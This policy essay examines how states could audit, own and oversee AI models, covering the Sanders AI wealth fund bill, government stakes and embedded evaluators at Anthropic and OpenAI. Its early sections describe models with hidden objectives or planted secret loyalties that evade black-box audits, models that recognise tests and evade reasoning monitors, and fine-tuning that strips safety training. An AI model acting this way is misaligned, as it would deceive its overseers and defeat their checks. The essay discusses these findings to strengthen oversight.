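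A simple calculation shows how little an empty result can mean. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a hidden objective, and it commissions an audit that would find one 22 per cent of the time, the average for the hardest group in AuditBench. If the audit finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the remaining chance is

(0.10 × 0.78) / (0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90) ≈ 0.08

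The ministry's estimate has fallen from 10 per cent to 8. With the best method, which has a 58 per cent success rate, it would fall to about 4.5 per cent. Real audits raise false alarms, and an AuditBench success could include nine wrong guesses that someone would have to investigate.

A public owner would learn more from auditing a model with two different methods than from using one method twice, because each method misses different behaviors. With chat alone, AuditBench's agent found an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. With Petri's conversations, it found the concern for animals in 37 attempts and the habit of agreeing with mistakes in 41.

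### Models that recognise tests

Auditors who test a model by talking to it assume that it behaves the same way under examination as in use. That assumption is becoming less safe. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, wrote in its reasoning much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol that it might be under evaluation, according to the news site Transformer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

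Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing that it was under evaluation, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings come from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Researchers detect this awareness mostly from what models write. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" about models' reasoning becoming harder to monitor, and that no available method could replace this monitoring well.

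Auditors can respond by making tests more like real work. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the system prompts, tools and code from real use. One kind of audit improved from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent on their measure of how hard it is to tell audit conversations from real ones, though the tests were still recognisable much of the time. A public body that runs its own model already has this material, while an outside tester of a commercial model has to ask for it.

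Tools that read a model's internal activity have an advantage here in principle, because they do not depend entirely on what the model writes. They would still have to work on a model that behaves differently when it detects an audit, and the planted behaviours in AuditBench do not test that.

### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if it covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions could help a small group seize power. A model with a secret loyalty could favour its beneficiary in situations that nobody planned for, without the trigger that a typical backdoor needs, so an auditor has no fixed phrase or answer to look for.

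A hidden loyalty is particularly dangerous when a state owns the model. Someone who wants to seize power or rig an election normally needs the cooperation of many officials, and some of them will refuse or talk to the press. If a model does part of their work, such as drafting police orders or choosing whom the tax agency investigates, its hidden loyalty could replace the cooperation of hundreds of people. The leader who would benefit may also appoint the head of the agency that trains the model, so government officials could be the ones who plant the loyalty.

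Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small models with a loyalty of this kind to test whether auditors could find it. The models encouraged users to take harmful action when the users held extreme views that would help a particular politician, but otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of conversations designed to bring it out.

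Auditors who could only question the models and did not know which politician to suspect never detected the loyalty in their scripted attempts, even when they knew what kind of user brought it out. When they knew the politician's name, the best combination of method and model succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts. An automated auditor given both the name and the circumstances also produced false alarms, getting loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations with a small model that had no loyalty training.

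Comparing a model's answers about different people helps with the false alarms. Lamerton and Roger asked a loyal model the same questions about its favoured politician and four others, changing only the name. It gave loyal answers 18 per cent of the time for the favoured politician and 4 to 8 per cent for the others. The auditor has to guess both the beneficiary and the circumstances, so trying every combination would take far too many tests. But for a state model, the list of obvious possible beneficiaries is fairly short: the head of government, a few ministers and party leaders, the owners of the main suppliers, and some foreign governments. One of AuditBench's planted behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

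Reading the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate random samples of 100 training conversations for anything worrying. When an eighth of the data promoted the loyalty, five of the seven highest-rated conversations were genuine examples. When about 3 per cent did, one of the three highest-rated was genuine, which is still enough to start an investigation. They caution that a more sophisticated attack might get past such a monitor. They expect methods that use the weights to work better than questioning alone, because simple tests of internal activity have detected backdoors before, but they did not try such methods on their loyal models.

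### What access to internals adds for a public owner

For now, the weights help an auditor mainly by removing restrictions on how to question a model. The three best methods in AuditBench needed control over the exact text the model received. A chat window does not give that control, but an owner with the weights has it. Reading the model's internal activity gives an auditor more leads to check by other means, but an auditor cannot yet use it to certify that a model has no hidden objective.

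The training data may be more useful than the weights for detecting a deliberately planted objective, the threat a state should fear most. The planted documents revealed the whole scheme in the 2025 game, and the training data exposed the loyal models when questioning did not. An AI monitor could read all of Apertus's roughly 4.2 million sample conversations rather than 100 of them, and people could check the ones it flagged.

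A public owner should therefore keep every version of the model from before and after each stage of training, and all the post-training data, including the ratings and the judge models. Without the earlier versions, an auditor cannot make the comparison that Kocher and colleagues recommend as a first step. A company that sells the state a finished model might not hand over the earlier versions or the data unless the contract requires it.

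Because of the risk of secret loyalties, the government that runs the model should not be alone in holding this material. If a minister chooses the auditors and receives their report in private, the auditors could miss a loyalty to that minister, or find one without the public ever learning of it. Auditors appointed by parliament, with a guaranteed role for the opposition, would be harder to silence. They would also need the power to delay the model's use. A suspicious feature or a strange list of tokens can take weeks to explain, and a ministry eager to use its model will be tempted to treat an unexplained finding as harmless.

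## The Sanders bill and government shares in AI companies

A public body that builds its own model has the weights, earlier versions and training data that auditors need. The most prominent US proposals would instead make the public a shareholder in private AI companies, and shareholders do not normally see this material.

The most ambitious proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced on 18 June 2026. It would put half of every large AI company into a public fund. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, bases its $7 trillion estimate on the companies' current valuations.

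### How half of each company would become public

The bill imposes a one-time tax that companies would have to pay in newly issued stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. The old owners would keep their shares, but each would represent half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued more shares, for instance to employees, it would owe the Treasury an equal number, so the public's half could not shrink.

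The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, so it would hold half the votes even in companies whose founders own stock with extra votes. Suppose again that a company has 100 shares and that its founder's 15 carry ten votes each. Under the bill, the company would issue the Treasury 15 more ten-vote shares and 85 more ordinary ones. The Treasury would then hold 235 of 470 votes, and the founder's votes would fall from 64 per cent of the total to 32 per cent.

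The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. The libertarian magazine Reason points out that the tax would cover Nvidia, Dell, Tesla and Waymo. The headline of its article, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, is wrong because the payment would be yearly.

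The bill uses gross receipts only as a threshold. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, misreads this in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* when it objects that the tax would take money that unprofitable companies need to reinvest. But the tax would make it harder for companies to raise capital. If a company sold new shares to investors for $100 million at a fair price, half of the added value would go to the public, and the existing private owners would lose $50 million.

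Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. For a $7 trillion fund, that would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. Sanders said the fund could not sell its shares and that the money would come from company dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was making a profit at the time. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, support the bill but expect dividends of only tens of billions of dollars a year. Dividends of $50 billion would be about $150 per person.

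### Who would cast the public's votes

A new body within the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would vote the shares. The president would appoint its seven members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent. Five seats would be reserved for people with backgrounds in labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one in the five years after leaving.

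Sanders's office describes the candidates as coming from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress". Under the bill, the Senate majority leader draws up the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House draws up the lists for the other three. Senior members of the minority party must be consulted on five seats but cannot add anyone to a list. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, but a president and congressional leaders who agreed with one another could probably find three sympathetic people outside it.

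The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so if a new model would eliminate many jobs but keep its developer solvent, the commissioners would have to decide which mattered more.

They would also choose people to represent the fund on each company's board. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article he wrote before publishing the bill, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on every board. Under the bill, the commission must fill as many seats as its shares entitle it to. That number depends on each company's voting rules, so half the seats are not guaranteed.

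### No right to inspect a model

The bill gives neither the public nor the commission any special right to inspect a model, its training data or its training records. It does not create a right to publish findings about a model or require companies to answer requests for information. A new reporting rule requires large buyers of AI to tell the tax authority whom they paid and how much, which would help identify the companies that owe the tax.

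The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes at least once a quarter. These records would show little about how a company trains its models, because shareholders rarely vote on that.

It would also have to publish a yearly report on positions taken in boardrooms. The report could leave out anything that another law protects, and would have to leave out material non-public information, which means facts the company has not published that a reasonable investor would want to know. If auditors found a hidden objective in a company's best model, that finding would almost certainly be material non-public information, so the report would omit one of the things the public most needed to know.

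The rule for this report also has a drafting error. It covers the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, but another clause bars commissioners from serving on those boards, so the rule, read literally, applies to nobody. Congress could easily fix this by naming the fund's representatives instead.

Citizens could still use the Freedom of Information Act to ask for the commission's own records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. The act also covers corporations that the government controls, and courts would probably have to decide whether owning half a company counts as control. In Spain, Civio won access to BOSCO's source code partly because the state itself had written the program to perform a public task. An American citizen asking for OpenAI's training code would have a much weaker case.

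### What a shareholder, a director and a regulator can learn

Without special rights in the bill, the commission would rely on ordinary company law. For many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that is Delaware law.

| Role | What they could learn about a training run | What they could tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | What board minutes and papers contain, if the request has a proper purpose | Little, because the company can insist on confidentiality |
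| Director | In principle, anything in company records that bears on a director's work | Very little without the company's consent |
| Regulator | Whatever the law allows it to demand | Whatever the law allows it to publish |

A shareholder in a Delaware company who wants to see its records must give a reason related to their interest as a shareholder. Since 2025 the law has normally limited shareholders to formal documents such as minutes, papers prepared for the board and annual accounts. The law's list of these documents does not include training logs, data or weights. A shareholder might therefore learn that a training run had produced a model that deceived its testers if managers had told the board, but probably not otherwise.

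Directors can see much more because they oversee the company and can examine its records for any purpose reasonably related to that work. A public director could therefore ask for test results or training logs. The bill might strengthen such a request because it makes advancing public safety and the commission's other goals a "proper purpose" for the fund's representatives.

But directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality. Delaware courts have often allowed a director who openly represents one shareholder to share information with that shareholder, so a public director could probably brief the commission. Giving the same information to a newspaper or a congressional committee would be far riskier. The bill protects representatives from liability for advancing its goals, and someone who disclosed a dangerous defect might rely on that protection. The restriction on the commission's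 own report, however, suggests that Sanders did not intend to allow such disclosures.

Regulators can get information about AI models without owning shares in the companies that develop them. The European Commission can already demand it for models sold in the EU. American officials have weaker powers. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order asks companies to submit models for a voluntary 30-day government review. Several bills in Congress would go further, and one would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

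### Why it is easier to block than to command

Sanders told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments in AI. Holding half the votes in a company would give the public some of that ability. For example, a merger normally needs the support of more than half of all shares. If the public held 100 of a company's 200 shares, it could block any merger alone, but it would need the support of at least one other share to approve one.

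In many other shareholder votes, only the shares represented at the meeting count. If the holders of 10 private shares stay away, the public has 100 of the remaining 190 votes, a majority. It could then win every contested board seat at a company that elects its directors by simple voting. If a few founders and investors hold all the private shares and always vote, they and the public would more likely have to negotiate over the board.

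Suppose the board has five public directors and five private ones. A tied vote defeats a motion, so the public directors could block a new data centre or a military partnership. But they would need a private director's vote to make the company remove a source from its training data, rewrite its charter or give outside auditors the model weights.

A tie also leaves existing arrangements in place. Managers at an AI company may already have authority to start training runs and release models, and the public directors could not block a release that never came to a vote. They would need a sixth vote to withdraw that authority, so the power to block board decisions would not necessarily slow the company down. Their best leverage would be to refuse to approve the annual budget or a new chief executive until the private directors agreed to safety reviews.

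The bill also bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates their competitive conduct, even unintentionally. Trying to make every developer delay models above a certain level of ability would probably break this rule. The commission might persuade one company to wait, but that company's rivals could then overtake it. A regulator with authority from Congress could impose the same limit on all developers.

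### Intel and other stakes without control

The US government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million shares, 9.9 per cent of the company, at $20.47 each. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Intel's securities filings describe a passive stake with no board seat and no information rights. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

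The deal also cancelled the terms of an earlier $2.2 billion grant to Intel that let the government recover money or share in profits. The stake's value had risen on paper from $8.9 billion to $42 billion by July 2026, but the stake gives the public less say than an ordinary investor with the same holding would have. Fortune (2026) reports that a shareholder lawsuit is seeking to undo the deal.

The rights attached to a share can matter more than the size of the holding. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the U.S. government kept a "golden share", a single share with special powers. Wilkins and Tucker write that within months the Trump administration had forced the company to reopen a plant in Granite City, Illinois. A golden share in an AI company could carry a right to inspect training records or veto a release without the public having to own half the company.

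By 1 December 2026 the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In July, Roytburg found no single list of the government's holdings. They were spread across at least four agencies, and the most complete public record came from a think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations. By contrast, when the government bought shares during the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a special inspector general who reported every quarter. If the government does not publish a full list of its holdings, it is unlikely to tell citizens much about what those companies are doing.

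### Trump's interest and OpenAI's 5 per cent

President Trump said in June 2026 that he was discussing with AI executives whether the government could acquire "pieces" of their companies. NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives* reports that these talks had been going on for more than a year. The stakes would be voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). The White House did not say how large the stakes would be or how it would use them. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children.

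Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies but that he could not support a 50 per cent stake. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5 per cent stake. According to The Next Web (2026), the company would donate the shares and wanted its rivals to do the same. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part.

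| | Sanders bill | OpenAI's reported idea | Intel stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public share | 50% | 5% | 9.9% |
| How the public gets it | Compulsory tax in stock | Donation | Agreement with the company |
| Board seats | As many as the votes allow | None reported | None |
| Special right to inspect models or records | None | None reported | None |
| Position in early December 2026 | No sign of progress beyond committee | No sign of a deal | In force, under legal challenge |

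Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, and Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. OpenAI's idea of giving the US government a 5% stake, worth $42.6 billion, would probably need Congress's approval too, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*.

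The government has influenced OpenAI without owning any of it. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that the company changed its plans during talks with the administration before a release. Altman did not describe the changes, so the public cannot tell whether they made the model safer or merely pleased the president.

### The case for public votes

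Sanders's main argument is that the public should own part of what AI companies have built, because the companies trained their models on books, journalism, code and conversations that millions of people produced, mostly without asking or paying them. This is a good argument for sharing the money, but it supports voting rights less directly. Someone whose writing helped train a model may deserve compensation without having a claim to sit on the developer's board.

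Wilkins and Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, offer a better argument for the votes. They point out that Americans cannot elect OpenAI's directors or vote on whether a model should put users' engagement above accuracy. Public shares would let elected officials influence such choices from inside the company. Regulation and lawsuits can take years, and AI companies may have replaced a model several times by then.

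Wilkins and Tucker's best evidence that a state can use shares for public purposes is Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which was built with oil and gas money. The fund votes to limit executive pay and presses more than 7,000 companies to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. This counters the claim that a state investor will always put returns first. But no fund in their examples decides how a company designs a complicated product. They also go too far in suggesting that one public representative on a board could cancel a manager's instructions, since a single director cannot give orders.

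They warn that a cautious government might never oppose management, and a corrupt one might use its board seats to enrich the president's family. They want Congress to oversee the government's shareholder votes as it oversees regulation. The Sanders bill contains no procedure for this, although Congress could examine the published voting record.

### The case against politicians in the boardroom

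American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, warns that companies would compete for political favour. A supplier might win a contract because of its relationship with the White House rather than the quality of its product. Private directors might also give in to the government's representatives because the government also buys their models and can punish them through regulation. The public's five votes out of ten could then work like a majority, without any formal decision that voters could examine.

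The institute also doubts that the ban on coordination would work, because representatives at rival companies would all pursue the same goals. The institute goes too far in calling common ownership generally illegal, since large investment funds routinely own shares in competitors. But federal law restricts one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, and the concern behind that rule applies here too.

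Reason objects that the fund's representatives could vote against the company's financial interests, even though the fund depends on the company's success. Supporters can reply that allowing such votes is the purpose of the bill, since a public director who always voted for the highest profit would add nothing to an ordinary board. But supporters who make this reply give up much of the promised dividend, and Sanders has advertised both the dividend and public control.

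Each party has reason to fear how the other would use the shares. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has cautioned against government stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how to use such stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election. The bill has no rule, like those that protect public broadcasters, to stop the commission from trying to change a model's political answers after each election.

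### Owning a company and regulating it

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it restricts that company. OpenAI was worth a reported $852 billion. If regulators delayed a model and the company's value fell by a tenth, a 5 per cent public stake would lose about $4 billion on paper, and a 50 per cent stake about $43 billion.

This conflict would have arisen immediately in OpenAI's case. The report of a 5 per cent donation appeared days after Washington had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that a stake would give the government a vested interest in later decisions of this kind. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation. It could be reasonable for OpenAI to give up 5 per cent of the company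 if that made the government hesitate to stop it.

R Street argues that a promised dividend would worsen the conflict. Voters who had received $1,000 one year would expect it the next. A president facing re-election would have a strong reason to push companies towards quick profits, even if that meant releasing models too early. Investors might also expect a rescue if a company failed. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but R Street points out that the government repeatedly rescued the mortgage companies it sponsored, even though their debt carried a statement that the United States did not guarantee it.

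Governments do sometimes regulate industries that bring them money. For example, they restrict smoking even though they collect large sums from cigarette taxes. The conflict of interest therefore puts pressure on regulators but doesn't guarantee that they will fail. That pressure would be weaker if the regulator were independent of the people who manage the shares. Under the Sanders bill, however, the same president would appoint the commissioners and the heads of most of the agencies that regulate AI companies.

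The government could also use its shares to avoid regulating openly. An American agency that writes a rule normally has to publish a draft, consider objections and defend the result in court. A public director could get the same change in a private meeting, and the bill protects board actions from legal challenge if they advance its goals. That would be faster, as Wilkins and Tucker want, but companies and citizens would lose the chance to object.

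### From the voter to the training team

Suppose a citizen believes that an AI company is training its model to flatter users and wants it to stop. She can vote for a president and members of Congress who agree with her, though her choice will also affect taxes, health care and other policies. If they win, they can fill vacancies on the commission, but sitting commissioners serve five-year terms, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

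That protection makes it harder for a president to take over the commission, but also harder for voters to change its course. It may not hold in practice, since Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 even though the law protected them in the same terms.

Congress could question the commissioners at hearings, but it could not use the annual budget to pressure the commission, because the fund would pay the commission's costs. The bill would require the commission to publish how it voted, but not to explain its votes or report to Congress. Publishing the votes would provide transparency but would not by itself make the commission politically accountable.

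If the commission agreed with the citizen, it would ask its representatives on the company's board to act. A representative who ignored the request would be hard to replace before the next election of directors, because shareholders usually need more than half of all votes to remove a director and the commission would have exactly half. Private shareholders could not sue a representative for advancing the commission's goals, and the citizen would have no right to sue.

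The representatives would then have to win a majority on the board, and the board would have to instruct the chief executive. The training team would receive an instruction such as "reduce flattery" and decide which sample answers, raters and reward models to change. Most directors could not judge whether the team had succeeded. They would depend on the company's own tests unless they persuaded the rest of the board to hire outside auditors and give the auditors the weights and post-training data.

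In Amsterdam, one alderman had the results of the Smart Check pilot and the authority to end it, and he answered to a council that could question him. Under the Sanders bill, the people who knew most about the model would be the least directly accountable to voters, and no elected official could order a change.

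## Inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI: oversight of models that are not published

A state that built a frontier model, or owned half of a company that did, would have to decide how much of it to publish. The Apertus team could publish its weights and data scripts partly because the model is too weak to be very dangerous. A responsible owner of a frontier model might keep its weights secret, leaving citizens to depend on inspectors. No state has yet appointed inspectors for a frontier model of its own. The closest existing arrangements are at Anthropic and OpenAI, two private companies that agreed to admit outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026.

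### Three reasons for secrecy

An owner might keep a model secret to prevent misuse, for example by criminals who want help breaking into computers. It might also fear that a rival company or foreign state will steal the weights and use the model. Or it might want to protect a commercial advantage, because competitors who learn how it trained the model can build a similar one more cheaply.

Public ownership would not reduce the danger of misuse, since a criminal can do as much damage with a public model as with a private one. It would not prevent theft either, and a government's own model might attract more foreign spies.

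The commercial reason for secrecy would mostly disappear if a public body built the model as a public service. Spain's Supreme Court reasoned similarly about BOSCO when it gave little weight to the state's copyright in a program made outside the market. But if the public owned shares in a developer, it would have a financial reason for secrecy, because its dividends would depend on the company staying ahead of competitors. A government might also keep training methods secret to stay ahead of other countries.

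Companies often give several reasons at once for withholding information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A public owner should state which reason applies to each thing it withholds, because some reasons stop applying sooner than others. Instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous even after competitors have moved on and training methods have lost their commercial value.

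### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic offered a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

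A head start helps defenders only if they can use it. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could do this because users' requests went through a service it controlled. If it had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, it could not have added safeguards to other people's copies in June.

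Anthropic also decided who got the model first. A public owner in the same position would have to choose which hospitals, banks and power companies to protect first, and their customers would have good reason to want a parliament to question that choice.

### Why an owner cannot take weights back

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can copy them and run the model without an internet connection. The operator of a hosted model can block a user, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model, but once the weights are public, the owner cannot do any of this to downloaded copies.

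People can also train the safeguards away, because post-training leaves most of a model's dangerous abilities in place. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's customisation service, where the company can screen the examples that customers submit, which it could not do if people downloaded the weights and trained the model themselves.

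Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training gives more lasting protection. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models were hard to reteach this material, even over 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it. Filtering probably works less well against hacking, because attackers and the programmers who repair software need much of the same knowledge.

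### The case for open release

Supporters of open release ask how much a published model adds to what people can already do with search engines, existing software and other models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) concluded that research had not yet established the added risk from open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. The benefits are clearer. Researchers can study an open-weight model without its owner's permission, small companies and poorer countries can adapt it, and no single owner controls access. The last benefit would be especially valuable for a state model, because a government that alone held the most capable model would gain a great deal of power over its citizens.

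Secrecy may also give little time before other developers catch up. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, they could be expected to reach its level around November 2026.

The evidence of Kapoor and colleagues came from much weaker models, so it is of little use in judging one with a sudden jump in hacking ability. An owner who is too cautious can still publish the weights later, but published weights cannot be taken back. Tan and colleagues, who favour open models, acknowledge that these are often less safe than closed ones, because volunteers and underfunded groups cannot keep up the necessary testing and monitoring.

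A public owner could reasonably withhold a model at first and commit to publishing its weights once freely available models can do the same things. Until then, someone other than the owner would have to inspect the model.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

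Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because a model can do harm while the company uses it internally, long before the public gets it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, which testing the model cannot reveal, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

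The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that METR's team can use roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data, confidential legal advice and the design of its models. It reasons that evaluators also work with its competitors, and that a leak of the design would be damaging, while the design rarely matters to a risk assessment. When the design does matter, staff can share it with internal approval.

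Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its analysis. It can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, and Anthropic has the final say on what belongs in those categories. METR can tell the public how much access it received and whether it considers a removal justified. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need its approval to publish anything.

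Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order it to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". That was a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which give METR more freedom to publish than it had before, but Anthropic still admits METR voluntarily.

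### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations, each with a separate task:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers.
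- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He argues that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Transluce confirms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like".

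| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspectors may see | Most internal tools and systems, but not customer data, legal advice or model design | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Who may remove or delay findings | Anthropic can require removals in agreed categories but cannot veto a report | OpenAI sees the report first and can request removals and delays |
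| Who pays | METR took no fee for its autumn assessment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI pays for computing, devices and workspace |
| Who can end the arrangement | No law requires Anthropic to continue it | It ends after six weeks, and a longer assessment needs a new agreement |

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. This restriction is serious because outsiders have no other way to test an internal model, so the public would not find out if Transluce discovered that one was deceiving its users.

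Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand that a finding be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal affected its conclusions.

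### Money, access and independence

METR depends on the companies it inspects for access, but not for fees. In August 2026, it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any of them could leave the exercise without the public finding out. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies made it slower to object to removals. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant.

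Staff can also have conflicts of interest. One member of METR's autumn team at Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work.

Anthropic is directly paying another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or the government to pay evaluators, but neither kind of funding exists yet. A state that owned a model could solve this problem fairly easily. Parliament could give the inspectors their own budget, guarantee their access by law and bar them from working for the developer for some years afterwards.

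More inspectors also mean more people who could leak or lose secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### What the inspectors have told the public

Inspectors can correct what a company says about itself. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR reviewed the assessment in October and agreed, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. A citizen who read only the company's conclusion might have credited the safeguards with keeping the risk low and expected them to keep working as models improved.

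METR wrote this review under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block it or remove any part, but Anthropic did neither. METR had seen a fuller version of Anthropic's report than the public had, and it recommended publishing four of the things Anthropic had omitted from the public version.

The public learned less from the next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers.

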